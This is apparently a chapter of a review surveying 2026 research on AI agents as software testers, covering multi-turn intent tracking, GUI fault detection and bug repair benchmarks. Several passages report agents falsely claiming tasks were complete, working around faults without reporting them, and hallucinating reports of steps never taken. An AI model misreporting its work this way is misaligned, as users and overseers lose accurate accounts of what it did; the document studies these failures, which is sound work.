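In the database results, five of the eight models, from four different companies, scored either 42% or 43%, which suggests that the scores partly reflect the format of the test. Chen and colleagues also scored only the last reply and capped each reply at 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words), including any reasoning, so their figures are not directly comparable with the original ones.

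Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, found a much smaller loss in maths. They left the models at their default reasoning settings and held back details only twice. GPT-5.5's maths score fell from 99% to 96%, but its score on a search task fell from 65% to 46% under the same conditions. When the conversations also included two corrections and two switches between tasks, its maths score dropped to 80.5%.

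At the end of each turn, Tack and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 what the user currently wanted. It was right 98% of the time after the user had added two late details and 96% after two corrections, but only 82% after two task switches. In a separate test, they gave GPT-5.5 a correct summary of the user's wishes at every turn. This raised its score on database queries after task switches from 65% to 75%. It scored 80% when it received only the final task. Losing track of the goal seems to explain much, but not all, of the drop from 80% to 65%.

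Their most relevant results for an autonomous agent come from 50 tasks in repairing real software, where the harness allowed at least 100 tool calls per turn. With six changes along the way, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate went from 86% to 84% and DeepSeek V3.2's stayed at 76%, but GPT-5.1's fell from 72% to zero because it kept running out of calls. It used most of them to search and read files, and fewer than 4 in 100 ran or changed anything. A tester who worked like this would study the program for the whole session and rarely use it.

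Chen and colleagues also tested whether models can drop an idea. In one problem, Jairus earns $0.80 per task and Jenny earns $0.50, and the user asks how much more Jairus earns than Jenny for 20 tasks. The user suggests changing his pay to $0.90, then withdraws the suggestion. GPT-5.6 Luna used $0.90 anyway and answered $8 instead of $6. Across the eight models, a withdrawn suggestion lowered accuracy by 8 points. More than half of this drop may come from the longer conversation, since two neutral questions about the same detail lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. But in a larger group of ten models, the withdrawn suggestion appeared in 60% of the new errors. This would be a serious fault in an exploratory tester, who has to form many hunches about a program and give up most of them.

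### Learning to wait

Some of these failures are habits that training can change. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes training Llama 3.1 8B to hold off answering when a request was incomplete, which raised its accuracy on split instructions from 45% to 72%. GPT-4o-mini wrote the training replies, but accuracy still reached 70% when Llama wrote them itself. Llama could evidently already write sensible replies that put off answering, but it didn't do so by default.

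Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, trained models to keep a short running memory in place of the growing conversation. They trained only on split maths problems, but the models also improved on harder maths and on questions about long texts. Chen and colleagues used two copies of the same model. One received the instruction split across a conversation, and the other, which stayed unchanged, received it whole. At each word of the first copy's answer, they adjusted that copy towards the second copy's next-word probabilities. On split instructions, this raised Gemma 4 26B's score from 40% to 83% on tool calls and from 42% to 64% on databases, though its score on code fell slightly. A model can therefore learn to overcome at least part of whatever held five models at 42% or 43%.

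Letting models reason at more length also helps, although Laban and colleagues saw no benefit from it in 2025. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations, longer reasoning raised the scores of five model families by 7 to 14 points. The gains were smallest on items that required a model to hold back from acting.

Much of the training evidence comes from small models that practised on the same sort of conversation they were tested on. Still, an 8-billion-parameter model can learn from its own examples to wait for information, so it is hard to argue that models can't do this. Learning what to ask may be harder, and it matters whenever the user won't supply the missing information without being asked.

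### Patients who had to decide what to mention

Simulated users always reveal everything eventually, but real people may not. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomised experiment with 1,298 people in the UK. They worked with doctors on ten medical scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to a life-threatening brain bleed (Reuters, 2026). Participants received details of symptoms, lifestyle and medical history, and had to work out what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all old models by the time the study appeared in February 2026. The others used whatever source they would normally use at home.

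StatsChat's *Medical chatbots* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, reports that the models recognised the condition in nearly every case when they received the scenario directly, without a participant. But people who consulted the models made no better decisions than people who used other sources, such as an ordinary internet search. In The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), Adam Mahdi, the study's senior author, says he had doubted that tidy medical questions were a good guide to real use because medicine "is messy, is incomplete".

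The participants had the facts in front of them and the models could recognise the conditions, so the failure arose in the interaction between them. Someone with a terrible headache may not think to mention that it came on within seconds, which is a warning sign of a bleed. A doctor would ask about this, but a chatbot that waited to be told would never find out. A tester who waited for a program's faults to appear would miss them in the same way. Poor questioning is one possible explanation, but a chatbot may also have given good advice that the participant didn't recognise or follow.

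The study did not test a chatbot instructed to take a medical history before giving advice, so it can't show whether these models were incapable of asking the right questions or would have asked them if told to. Newer models may do better at this, but they still have trouble as a medical conversation goes on. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a benchmark built from real patients' questions, GPT-5's average score fell from 75 on the opening question to 59 by the second follow-up, and GPT-4o's fell from 58 to 50. Part of the drop may be due to harder follow-up questions, since the patients presumably asked the easy ones first.

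## Real faults in phone apps: GUITestBench

An agent that can operate a program can look for problems without waiting for someone to mention them, by pressing things and seeing what happens. In *GUITester*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how well agents notice faults this way on Android phones. They collected 26 real faults in 12 apps from public bug reports on GitHub, and wrote 143 tasks that would each lead an agent to one of these faults. They called the collection GUITestBench, after the graphical user interface (GUI), the screens and buttons people use to operate a program.

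One of the apps stores cards with barcodes. If a user searches for a card, opens it and taps the back arrow, the app goes to its home page instead of the search results. One task leads the agent directly to this fault by telling it to search for "Phone", open the card called "Phone-OnePlus", note its ID and return to the list. Another asks only which of the "Phone" cards has a barcode of the type CODE_128. An agent that opens the wrong card first will have to go back, which triggers the fault. Gao and colleagues call the first kind of task defect-oriented and the second exploration-oriented.

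To write the second kind, they had a language model invent some tasks that led up to a fault and others that could follow it, and then combined them. They had an agent try each combination and kept only those on which it reached the place where the fault was. By Bach's definition this is not much exploration, since the task already determines most of where the agent looks. GUITestBench mainly tests whether an agent recognises a failure that it runs into while doing something else.

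### Working around a fault, or taking the blame for it

A to-do app in the benchmark has a "Clear Completed" command, which should remove finished tasks from the list. In the faulty version, the tasks stay on the list. A tester would write this down, but the agents tended not to.

Some agents looked for another way to remove the tasks. Gao and colleagues call this goal-oriented masking. Developers train these agents to complete users' requests, so the agents treat a broken control as an obstacle to get around. This is useful to someone who wants a train ticket, but not in testing, because an agent that gets around a fault can complete the request without reporting it.

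Others decided that they had missed the button. This is execution-bias attribution, in which an agent blames its own click for the program's fault. The suspicion is often reasonable, because agents that work from screenshots do miss. Su and colleagues checked a sample of their 2024 system's actions and found that the system had located the right element on the screen only 70% of the time.

Suppose an agent misses the control it is aiming for 30% of the time, and 1 control in 50 is dead. If it taps a control and nothing happens, the chance that the control is dead is only about 6%. The chance rises to 18% after a second failed tap, 43% after a third and 72% after a fourth. So an agent should assume at first that it missed, and suspect the program only after repeated failures. These figures assume that each attempt is independent, and an agent that taps the same wrong spot four times learns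 almost nothing from the last three taps.

The benchmark also contains simpler failures. In one task, the agent must open the Bitcoin support page in AndrOBD, a car-diagnostics app, and confirm that it loads, but tapping the option does nothing. GUI-Owl-32B, a model trained to operate screens, tried twice and reported that the task was complete. MAI-UI-8B, another such model, also reported success. Both missed that the page had never appeared, which is a failure at the first of Endsley's levels, perceiving the relevant facts. Neither had worked around the fault or attributed it to its own mistake.

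### Four agents instead of one

Gao and colleagues' remedy, GUITester, divides the work among four agents.

1. The planner breaks the errand into steps and adds small tests along the way. It might have the agent type special characters into a search box, or reach the same screen by a different route.
2. The executor taps and types.
3. The monitor looks at the screen after each action and decides whether the step is done, still under way or has failed. If it has failed, the monitor stops the executor before it can find a way round.
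4. The reflector goes back over the run, with each tap marked on the screenshot, and decides whether the agent or the app was at fault.

An agent working alone tends to notice a problem, explain it and act on the explanation all at once. If it assumes that it missed the button, it taps again and doesn't report the problem. GUITester records the failure before looking for a cause, so its monitor doesn't have to explain what went wrong. The reflector can then check whether the tap landed on the button instead of relying on the executor's guess.

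During one GUITester run on the ESPN sports app, a panel closed unexpectedly when the executor tapped outside it, and a "Learn More" button did nothing. The reflector attributed the panel's closing to the agent and reported the button as a fault.

### Results

Each system attempted every task three times, and a fault counted as found if any of the attempts found it. On this measure the best existing model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, had an F1 (the combined score for recall and precision) of 33.35%. With the same model as its executor, GUITester scored 48.90%. On a single attempt the averages were 22.95% and 32.18%. These are the F1 scores over three attempts for each type of fault:

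| Fault | UI-TARS-1.5-7B alone | Inside GUITester |
|---|---|---|
| A control does nothing | 42.0 | 46.6 |
| A control gives the wrong result | 35.0 | 50.0 |
| A control leads to the wrong screen | 22.5 | 71.2 |
| Wrong result, no single control to blame | 14.3 | 12.5 |
| Wrong screen, no single control to blame | 22.2 | 26.1 |

Most of the improvement came from controls that led to the wrong screen. GUITester gained less than five points on dead controls, even though they are the standard example of goal-oriented masking. It found more of them, 45% compared with 36%, but its precision on them fell slightly.

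It made almost no difference to faults that have no single control to blame. In one of these, the agent creates a file, writes something in it, saves it and returns to the folder, which turns out to be empty. Every step seemed to work. The monitor judges one step at a time, so it is well placed to catch a wrong turn but poorly placed to notice that five successful steps have produced nothing. Likewise, GUITester raised F1 from 28.3% to 47.0% on faults that a single action triggers, and only from 20.5% to 23.4% on those that need several. (These two figures don't average out to the overall score, so they are probably less exact than they look.)

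GUITester reduced the difference between the two kinds of task. UI-TARS-72B, a larger model, scored 26.7% on tasks that led straight to a fault and 16.4% on tasks that passed through one. Inside GUITester, it scored 35.8% and 33.3%. Gao and colleagues credit the planner's extra tests, which expose the agent to more faults. But the other three agents couldn't make up for a weak executor. With GUI-Owl-32B in that role, GUITester scored only 22.1% over three attempts.

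The comparison has two weaknesses. The existing systems all used open models specialised in operating screens, most of them small, while GUITester used general-purpose models, with Qwen3-VL-Plus as planner and reflector and GPT-4o as monitor. Gao and colleagues didn't test these two models alone, so part of the gain may have come from using better models rather than from dividing up the work. The 143 tasks also covered only 26 faults, so a model that could recognise one fault might score on several tasks.

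Gao and colleagues drew up a checklist of what a bug looks like from the benchmark's own types of fault, and included it in the prompt for the existing models. One item was an action that has no effect after several attempts. A tester with an ordinary charter would have no such list, so the scores probably overstate how well the models would do without it. The list also makes the failures harder to excuse, because the models that tapped a dead button and carried on had been told that this was a bug.

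### Too many alarms

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and report faults that do not exist. GUITester allowed three seconds for each screen to load, so when a page in the Zillow property app loaded slowly, it reported the link as dead. In the ESPN app it tapped "UFC", arrived at a section on mixed martial arts and reported a navigation fault, apparently unaware that the UFC is a mixed martial arts organisation. Waiting longer would prevent the first mistake, but it would slow down every test and could make the agent miss faults that are visible only briefly.

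The 2024 system that Su and colleagues built, described earlier, had this problem on a larger scale. It followed "soap opera" tests, which combine ordinary uses of an app into an eventful scenario, and its bug-finding agent was told to think creatively. On the same 30 tests, the system made 68 valid reports and 52 false ones, while the six professionals made 57 valid reports and no false ones. Only two bugs appeared in both sets.

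The professionals reported more defects than the system, 51 to 23, although the system made more valid reports overall, 68 to 57. Forty-five of the system's reports were suggestions for improvement, such as adding a button to show or hide a password, compared with 6 of the professionals'. The system found fewer defects partly because it tried such ordinary things. One professional entered an extremely long username and password and found that they overlapped a button, while the system typed "your_username" and "password".

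Of the 52 false reports, 20 were unreasonable or unnecessary suggestions and 14 were hallucinations, including five about steps the system never carried out. Another 12 came from screenshots that showed a half-loaded page or missed an animation. The last 6 came from missed taps. In one, the system missed the lock icon and reported that a security panel had failed to open. This is the reverse of execution-bias attribution, because the system blamed the app for its own mistake. One missed tap was useful because it accidentally opened the sharing page, and the system found a real bug when it backed out.

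Su and colleagues had given the system expected behaviours taken from thousands of old bug reports on the same apps. When they replayed the same runs to the bug-finding agent without these expected behaviours, it made 25 valid reports instead of 68, and 59 false ones instead of 52. The screens were identical, so the difference came entirely from how well the agent could judge them. A new tester on a project has the same difficulty, but can ask a colleague or read the old bug reports.

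### Stronger models

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GUITestScape*, a larger benchmark from some of the same researchers, tested much better models on 508 faults in 61 Android apps. Nearly half were display faults, such as garbled text or badly aligned icons. The agents again had errands to run. For each fault, the study recorded whether the agent got to the right place, whether it set the fault off and whether it reported it. (A display fault counts as set off once it is on the screen.) These are the percentages on a single attempt, including two for Codex and Claude Code, the coding agents made by OpenAI and Anthropic:

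| System | Reached | Set off | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 68 | 55 | 7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 86 | 76 | 45 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90 | 82 | 47 |
| Codex with GPT-6 Astra | 95 | 86 | 55 |
| Claude Code with Opus 5.5 | 96 | 88 | 57 |

The small model that did best in the January study reported about one in seven of the faults it triggered, while the best system in this study reported nearly two in three. The January results therefore greatly understate what agents could do by the end of the year. Reaching and triggering faults are now mostly solved on tasks like these, but recognizing them is still the weak point. Chen and colleagues found agents mistaking an app's faults for their own errors.

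The coding agents' harnesses helped mainly by making the model check the results of its actions. In one run, Opus 5.5 tapped the wrong post and reported a navigation fault. Inside Claude Code, it tried the tap again, saw that the link worked and reported nothing. In another run, the task was to install a game, but the download list showed something else. Claude Code prompted both DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Opus 5.5 to look at the list. DeepSeek mistook the unrelated download for the game, while Opus compared it with the original request and noticed the mismatch.

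Chen and colleagues also tested the idea behind GUITester's monitor and reflector more directly. They let several agents navigate on their own and added a separate checker that saw the errand, the screens and the action history. The share of faults reported rose from 7% to 57% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B and from 41% to 71% for Seed-1.8, a general-purpose model. The checker uses Claude Opus 4.6 by default, so UI-TARS was getting help from a far stronger model. But Seed-1.8 with a checker did better than Opus 5.5 did in any harness, which suggests that a separate checker is useful in itself.

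The exact size of the gain is uncertain because people scored the runs that used the checker, while an automated judge scored the others. UI-TARS also appears to report more faults with the checker than it triggered without it, which a checker alone could not achieve.

### Finding somewhere to look

All these agents had a task or a scenario to follow. *Toward Autonomous UI Exploration* (Nica, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2025) measures how much of a program an agent discovers without either. Its benchmark, UIExplore-Bench, contains no planted bugs. It puts the agent in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, and counts the different functions that come into view over 2,000 actions. Links to a hundred different projects count as one function because they all do the same thing. Nica and colleagues compared the totals with the average for three people who had each explored for an hour.

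In the paper's own agent, GPT-4o proposed goals, such as creating a project, and ranked them by how new and important they seemed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then carried them out in the interface. The agent discovered 59.0% as many functions as the people did when it could see only the screen, and 77.2% as many when it could also read the page's structure.

This planning did not help on a GitLab already full of projects. Working from the screen, the agent scored 59.3%, while a program that clicked at random on anything clickable scored 67.6%. On an empty GitLab with no user accounts, the agent scored 57.6% and the random clicker 5.2%. Most functions there appear only after someone has registered and created a project, and random clicking almost never gets that far.

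The agent's curiosity could also hurt its performance. In one of three runs on a GitLab instance with an account but no projects, it failed to finish creating a project and then avoided trying again, because its rules favoured new things over old ones. In that run, it did about as well as the random clicker.

Both models date from 2024. Nica and colleagues measured people only on the full GitLab, so the percentages for the other versions are not a fair comparison with people. Seeing a function is much easier than testing it. Even with access to the page structure, only about 30% of the agent's actions were attempts to use a function for the first time.

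### Searching without an errand

*GUITAR-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) required agents both to find places to test and to recognise faults. It used 20 web apps planted with 95 faults modelled on real bug fixes. Each agent received a running app, a general instruction to explore it and report defects, and a limit of 300 actions. Claude Code with Opus 5.5 found 72.6% of the faults. The same model found 42.1% in a simple harness that showed it the last three screenshots, its own notes and a list of the pages it had visited. Five other models in that harness found 6.3% to 27.4%. These figures measure recall, which doesn't penalise false reports.

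Finding the right place was again the easier part. Claude Code reached 95% of the faults, and it did as well on those at least three steps from the starting page as on the rest. Compared with the simple harness, Claude Code mostly improved recognition. Opus 5.5 reported 87% of the faults it triggered in Claude Code and 62% of those it triggered in the simple harness.

These agents had no separate task to complete, so goal-oriented masking can't easily explain what they missed. Some saw a fault and treated it as normal or intended behavior. One agent entered 421 into a Roman numeral converter, got CDXX, which is 420, and concluded that the converter was working normally. Another saw that a dialog box stayed open after it had created an item, and assumed that the designers wanted people to be able to create several in a row. Marking the agent's click on a screenshot would not correct this second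 mistake, because the agent attributed the fault to the design and not to its own click.

The agents missed other faults because they didn't try the right combination of actions. In one app, the "Create" button stopped working whenever the search box contained text. None of the six models in the simple harness found this fault, and in nearly all the runs that reached the right screen, the agent never tried the button during a search.

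## Finding unreported bugs in web applications: SWEeper-Bench

GUITAR-Bench used planted faults, and its agents only had to report them. In *SWEeper-Bench*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had agents find and repair real bugs, one from each of 200 open-source web applications. The Princeton team looked for code changes that had fixed a bug users could see, and gave the agents the version from just before the change. They chose bugs that are hard to find but obvious once seen, and reproduced every one by hand. Each application's maintainers had considered the bug worth fixing.

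Each task began with a one-sentence request, which Bach would call a charter, such as "Find and fix issues in Focalboard's board sharing and membership." The agent had the source code, a running copy of the application, a command line and a browser it could operate by writing code. It did not have the original bug report, the official fix, the code's history or internet access. It could work for up to eight hours and decided what to test and when to stop.

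The rest of the prompt, though, made some of the choices a tester would normally make. It told the agent to use the application in the browser like a real user, and to keep exploring other screens after finding a first bug. It also required at least one change to the code, which gave the agent good reason to think there was a bug to find and no acceptable way to report that it had found none.

### Nine steps and two accounts

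Suppose Mira creates a board called "Q3 Launch Desk" in Focalboard, one of the task boards mentioned at the start, and shares it with Kade. She sees his name appear in the list of members and logs out. Kade logs in and refreshes the page, but the new board isn't in his sidebar. When Mira added him, the program saved his membership but didn't file the board under any category in his sidebar. The official fix is a single function call.

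Seeing this bug takes nine steps and two accounts. Everything looks right to Mira, and Kade can open the board if she sends him a link. A tester who checks sharing only from the owner's side will record a pass. To see the bug in the browser, the tester has to think to log in as Kade, which nothing on Mira's screen suggests. An agent that reads the code might instead find it by noticing that the function for adding a member doesn't update the member's sidebar.

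When an agent finished, the researchers applied its changes to a fresh copy of the application. A second model, GPT-5.6 Luna running in Codex, then followed written test instructions in the browser without seeing the code. The target test repeated the steps that expose the bug. For Focalboard, the second model had to log in as both users and judge only what appeared in the sidebar, because the board would also turn up in a search. The preservation test checked that nearby features still worked. A repair had to pass both tests but did not have to resemble the official fix, whereas the hidden code tests in many older benchmarks can reject a good repair that takes a different approach.

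Yao and colleagues ran the verifier three times on every unrepaired application and every official fix, and it gave the wrong verdict less than 1% of the time. They did not report how often it is wrong about partly correct repairs, which are harder to judge.

### Results

Each of the 15 agents paired a model with a harness, usually the one made by the model's own developer. These are the averages over the 200 tasks:

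| Model | Harness | Passed (%) | Minutes | Cost ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | Cursor | 59.0 | 12 | 6.41 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | Codex | 57.5 | 102 | 0.76 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 56.5 | 28 | 11.76 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 56.5 | 43 | 25.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 56.5 | 14 | 5.73 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 51.5 | 42 | 0.35 |
| Kimi K3 | Kimi Code | 48.5 | 90 | 10.19 |
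| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 47.0 | 58 | 1.38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 47.0 | 17 | 4.28 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Muse Code | 47.0 | 26 | 4.75 |
| GLM 5.3 | Codex | 43.5 | 20 | 2.53 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Codex | 42.0 | 17 | 0.15 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Codex | 39.5 | 23 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Codex | 35.0 | 23 | 1.64 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | Codex | 28.0 | 25 | 2.51 |

With 200 tasks, each score has a margin of error of about plus or minus 7 points, so the order of the top five is unreliable. Qwen 3.8 Max's last place is also weak evidence of how it compares with the other models, because it ran with its reasoning setting at "none" and all the others ran at high settings or above. None of the agents used Claude Opus 5.5, which did better than GPT-6 Astra on phone apps in GUITestScape, so the best achievable score was probably higher by the end of the year.

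The agents' repairs seldom broke anything. Between 97.5% and 100% passed the preservation test, and when an agent failed a task, it was nearly always because it had not fixed the target bug. Agents get no credit for repairing other real bugs. An agent that found three different faults in Focalboard's sharing but missed the empty sidebar would fail the task. The scores therefore measure how often an agent finds one particular bug in an area, and probably understate how useful its work would be to Focalboard's developers.

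### Where the runs fail

To see where the agents went wrong, Yao and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna read their trajectories alongside a description of each bug. Luna judged whether the agent had reached the right feature, identified the faulty behaviour and worked out its cause. The verifier's tests settled the last two stages. A run counts towards a stage only if it also got through all the earlier ones. The figures are averages over 14 of the agents:

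| Stage | Share of all runs (%) | Share of runs from the stage before (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the feature | 75.4 | 75 |
| Identified the faulty behaviour | 50.0 | 66 |
| Identified the cause | 43.8 | 88 |
| Repaired it | 41.0 | 94 |
| Broke nothing nearby | 40.8 | over 99 |

A quarter of the runs never reached the feature that contained the bug, even though the request named the area. In AbanteCart, a program for running online shops, Grok 4.6 repaired the handling of phone numbers, addresses and notifications on the customer's profile page. The bug was in the upload of an identity photo, and Grok stopped after about eight minutes without trying it. In GUITAR-Bench and GUITestScape, by contrast, the best agents reached the right place about 95% of the time. Real applications have more places to look, and these agents had no task that led them to the right one.

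Another quarter reached the feature but didn't identify the faulty behaviour. Yao and colleagues call this the biggest bottleneck, but the agents lost 25.4 points at this stage and 24.6 by failing to reach the feature, so the two obstacles are about equally large. The second stage also combines two kinds of failure that GUITestScape counted separately. Some agents never triggered the bug. In Answer, a program for question-and-answer sites, Grok accepted answers and reversed its decisions but never opened a question through its short link, where the fault lay. Other agents triggered the bug but didn't recognise it.

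Agents that identified the faulty behaviour usually went on to diagnose the bug correctly. When they didn't, they had often blamed the wrong part of the program. For example, Qwen 3.8 Flash saw that Audiobookshelf, an audiobook manager, failed to merge two authors, but it wrongly blamed letter case. The merge failed because the program was trying to add an entry that already existed.

Luna's judgements deserve some caution. By its count, 40.8% of runs reached the final stage, but the pass rates of the 15 agents average about 48%, and the average stays near 47% or above whichever agent is left out. So in at least 6% of runs, the repair passed both tests although Luna had not credited the agent with every earlier step. Some agents may have removed a bug by accident while rewriting the code around it. Luna may also have missed the point at which an agent understood the problem, in which case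 the early losses are somewhat smaller than they appear. Luna was also one of the models under test, and Yao and colleagues report no human check of its judgements.

### Four agents and an empty sidebar

The SWEeper-Bench paper examines four runs on the Focalboard task in detail. All four agents reached Kade's account, which displayed an empty sidebar. Claude Fable 5.1 and GLM 5.3 treated this as a bug and fixed it. GPT-6 Astra moved on to other bugs without comment. Claude Opus 5 considered the sidebar and concluded that the designers had intended it to be empty.

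Opus based this on the application's unit tests, which are small automated checks of individual pieces of code. The developers who wrote them had assumed that sharing a board doesn't update anyone's sidebar. Unit tests are reasonable evidence of what a program's developers want. But developers who forgot to update the sidebar were likely to forget it in the tests too, so the tests were hardly independent evidence that the behaviour was right. The better oracle was a user's expectation of being able to find a board that a colleague has shared with them.

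In Endsley's terms, Opus reached the first level, because it perceived that the board was missing, but not the second, because it didn't understand what that meant. Astra didn't mention the sidebar, so it is harder to tell at which level it failed. It may not have noticed the sidebar, or may have noticed it and thought nothing of it. As on GUITAR-Bench, goal-oriented masking is an unlikely explanation.

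All four agents thought to log in as the second user, which is a good test idea, but two of them got nothing from it. So the nine steps weren't always the difficult part of the Focalboard task. Four runs on one task are too few to show how often agents dismiss a bug they have seen.

### Given a bug report

Five of the agents repeated the tasks with a description of the bug in place of the one-sentence request. Their pass rates rose from between 35.0% and 51.5% to either 96.0% or 96.5%. GPT-5.6 Terra had trailed DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by 16.5 points and now trailed it by 0.5. The agents also worked more narrowly. Luna's typical patch shrank from 49 changed lines to 13, and Luna opened the browser about half as often.

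But these descriptions were better than most bug reports. The one for Focalboard says that sharing a board should put it in the new member's default sidebar category, which almost names the missing function call. Kade would more likely have written that he couldn't find the board Mira had shared with him. The 96% measures how well agents can repair a bug that somebody has already found, recognised and partly explained. It doesn't show which of those three kinds of help mattered most.

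Lieret, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-sweep*, come closer to answering this, because they also tried giving an agent only part of the information. They collected 100 code repositories (the complete source files of a program, with their history) containing 4,068 known bugs, and told agents to find and fix as many as they could. The agents worked from the command line, and hidden code tests decided whether each bug was gone. GPT-5.6 Sol did best in the paper but fixed only 4.7% of the bugs. On 20 of the repositories, Lieret and colleagues then gave it various hints:

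| What Sol received | Bugs fixed (%) |
|---|---|
| No hints | 4.8 |
| The names of the files to change | 11.0 |
| The lines to change | 19.2 |
| The lines to change, with a separate run for each bug | 39.2 |
| The original bug reports | 75.3 |
| The reports and the lines, with a separate run for each bug | 87.3 |

Sol fixed only two in five bugs when it was told exactly which lines to change and given one bug at a time. It fixed three in four when it was given the users' complaints without locations, even though it had to handle all the bugs in a repository in one run. Knowing what was wrong therefore helped far more than knowing where to look, which is good evidence that recognising a fault is a separate difficulty from finding the right place, at least in code. Missing background knowledge is unlikely to explain the result, because SWEeper-Bench includes only bugs that a careful reader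 could recognise from the repository alone.

Sol's 4.7% isn't comparable with the 59% in SWEeper-Bench, where an agent had to find one bug in a named area. Some of the repositories Sol was tested on contained more than 200 known bugs and over a million lines of code. In repositories with fewer than 25 known bugs, Sol fixed 14.9%. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, fixed 9.5% overall at less than half of Sol's cost, according to *全新代码智能体基准 SWE-sweep 发布* (杨, 2026), a report on SWE-sweep's first public ranking from the Chinese news site DoNews.

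### The unopened browser

Yao and colleagues also tested whether agents would use the browser without being told to. They removed the instruction for two agents but left the browser installed. Both had opened the browser every time when instructed to, but now GPT-5.6 Luna opened it on 2 of the 200 tasks and GLM 5.3 on 6. The agents instead read the code, ran commands and sent requests directly to the server, so they almost never saw the application as a user would.

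This resembles what Bolton and Bach call incuriosity, since the agents could use the browser but didn't. The comparison is a little unfair to the agents, because the researchers had also removed the line saying that a browser was installed, so an agent had to guess or check. A human tester would probably have asked for a browser, as the prompt still gave the address of the running application. The fault is easy to correct, because a harness can include the instruction in every prompt. But somebody has to notice that the agent needs it, and an agent may need other reminders that nobody has thought of yet.

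Without the sentence about using the browser, GLM's pass rate fell from 43.5% to 31.5%, a loss of 24 tasks. Luna's fell from 42.0% to 39.5%, a loss of only 5, which could easily be chance. Some of GLM's loss may have another cause, because the researchers removed the whole instruction that contained this sentence, including the part that told agents not to stop at the first bug.

Luna opened the browser on at most two tasks but still found and repaired the target bug on 79, which casts doubt on one of the benchmark's premises, that these bugs are hard to detect from code alone. Among the agents that had the instruction, more browser use did not mean better results either. Qwen 3.8 Max averaged 517 browser actions per task and came last, while Claude Fable 5.1 used the browser in only a quarter of its turns and tied for third.

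### More time

The eight-hour limit hardly mattered, since the average run lasted between 12 and 102 minutes. Qwen 3.8 Flash worked for nearly eight hours on each of three tasks without producing a repair. Comparing different models reveals little about whether any one of them would benefit from more time, so Yao and colleagues gave Luna, Terra and GLM 5.3 limits of 20, 40, 60 and 80 minutes on the same 40 tasks and told them to keep working until time ran out.

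All three agents did better with 40 minutes than with 20, and none gained from going beyond 40. With so few tasks, the differences are not statistically significant. But in the main experiment these agents had stopped on their own after about 20 minutes, so they may have been stopping slightly too soon. This fits the small trial described earlier, in which Claude Opus 4.5 found far more problems when a human tester kept prompting it. But the gain from extra time alone seems much smaller, which suggests that the tester's prompts did more than keep the model working.

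Starting again may fix more bugs than continuing from earlier work. In the five SWE-sweep repositories with the most bugs, Luna fixed 1.6% of the bugs in a single run, 3.5% in ten successive runs that each built on the last, and 4.1% in ten independent runs combined. The gap between 3.5% and 4.1% is small, but it is consistent with the earlier result for groups of human testers. Later work can also undo earlier fixes. Lieret and colleagues found 19 runs that ended with fewer bugs fixed than at an earlier point.

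Changing the harness made a modest difference. Luna scored between 35.0% and 42.5% in five coding harnesses and did best in Codex, which is made by the same company as Luna. Switching to Claude Code had raised Opus 5.5's score on GUITAR-Bench by far more, but the harness it replaced was much simpler.

### Projects with nothing to find

SWEeper-Bench doesn't measure false reports. If an agent "repairs" a feature that was working as intended, it is penalized only if the change breaks a feature in the preservation test. Luna's patches were more than three times as long when it had to find the bug itself. A developer would have to read all the extra lines, and nobody checked whether they fixed other real bugs or changed things that already worked.

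An earlier benchmark, *WebTestBench* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), gives some reason for concern. Models received 100 web applications that an AI tool had built, along with the instructions for building each one. A model had to write its own checklist and test every item. GPT-5.1 did best, with an F1 of only 26.4%. It found a third of the faults, and about three in four of its fault reports were for items that worked. The models' checklists covered around 80% of the ordinary functions but only about half of the rules a sensible user would take for granted, such as that two people can't book the same meeting room for overlapping times.

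*Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development* (2026) includes projects with no known bugs. Hong, Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 build 102 web applications from long, demanding specifications, and planted no bugs in them. People and several models then searched the applications repeatedly, until every new report was either wrong or a repeat. They found 190 bugs in 79 of the projects and none in the other 23.

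The agents being tested received a document describing each application's features and explored the application by writing code to control a browser. They had up to 250 turns and then submitted a list of bugs, which could be empty. Hong and colleagues scored each project on recall (the R-score) and precision (the P-score) and averaged the results. On a project with no known bugs, both scores are 1 if the agent reports nothing and 0 otherwise.

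Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest R-score, 42.6 out of 100, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest P-score, 48.6. An agent that never reported anything would score 22.5 on both, because it would be right about the 23 clean projects. Five of the 17 models, including GPT-5.4, had R-scores below 22.5.

The published percentages also imply that Opus 4.7 reported at least one bug in 12 of the 23 clean projects. One of these was BloomBox, a fictional gardening shop. Opus placed an order and reported that the shopping cart still showed seven items on the confirmation page when it should have been empty. The cart emptied after one more click, but Opus kept the complaint, saying that this was too late. It also complained that the shop shortened long product names and that the stock hadn't gone down, though it remarked that the unchanged stock might be by design. Opus had compared BloomBox with what online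 shops usually do. Comparable products are on Bolton's list of oracles, but here the comparison led to false reports.

The study's most useful comparison concerns the browser. Hong and colleagues tested Opus 4.7 in three ways, and working back from their scores gives roughly these results:

| How Opus 4.7 tested | Share of known bugs found, average over 79 projects | Clean projects with a false report | P-score |
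|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, controlled by code | 41% | 12 of 23 | 38.3 |
| Browser, with mouse and keyboard | 31% | 14 of 23 | 27.8 |
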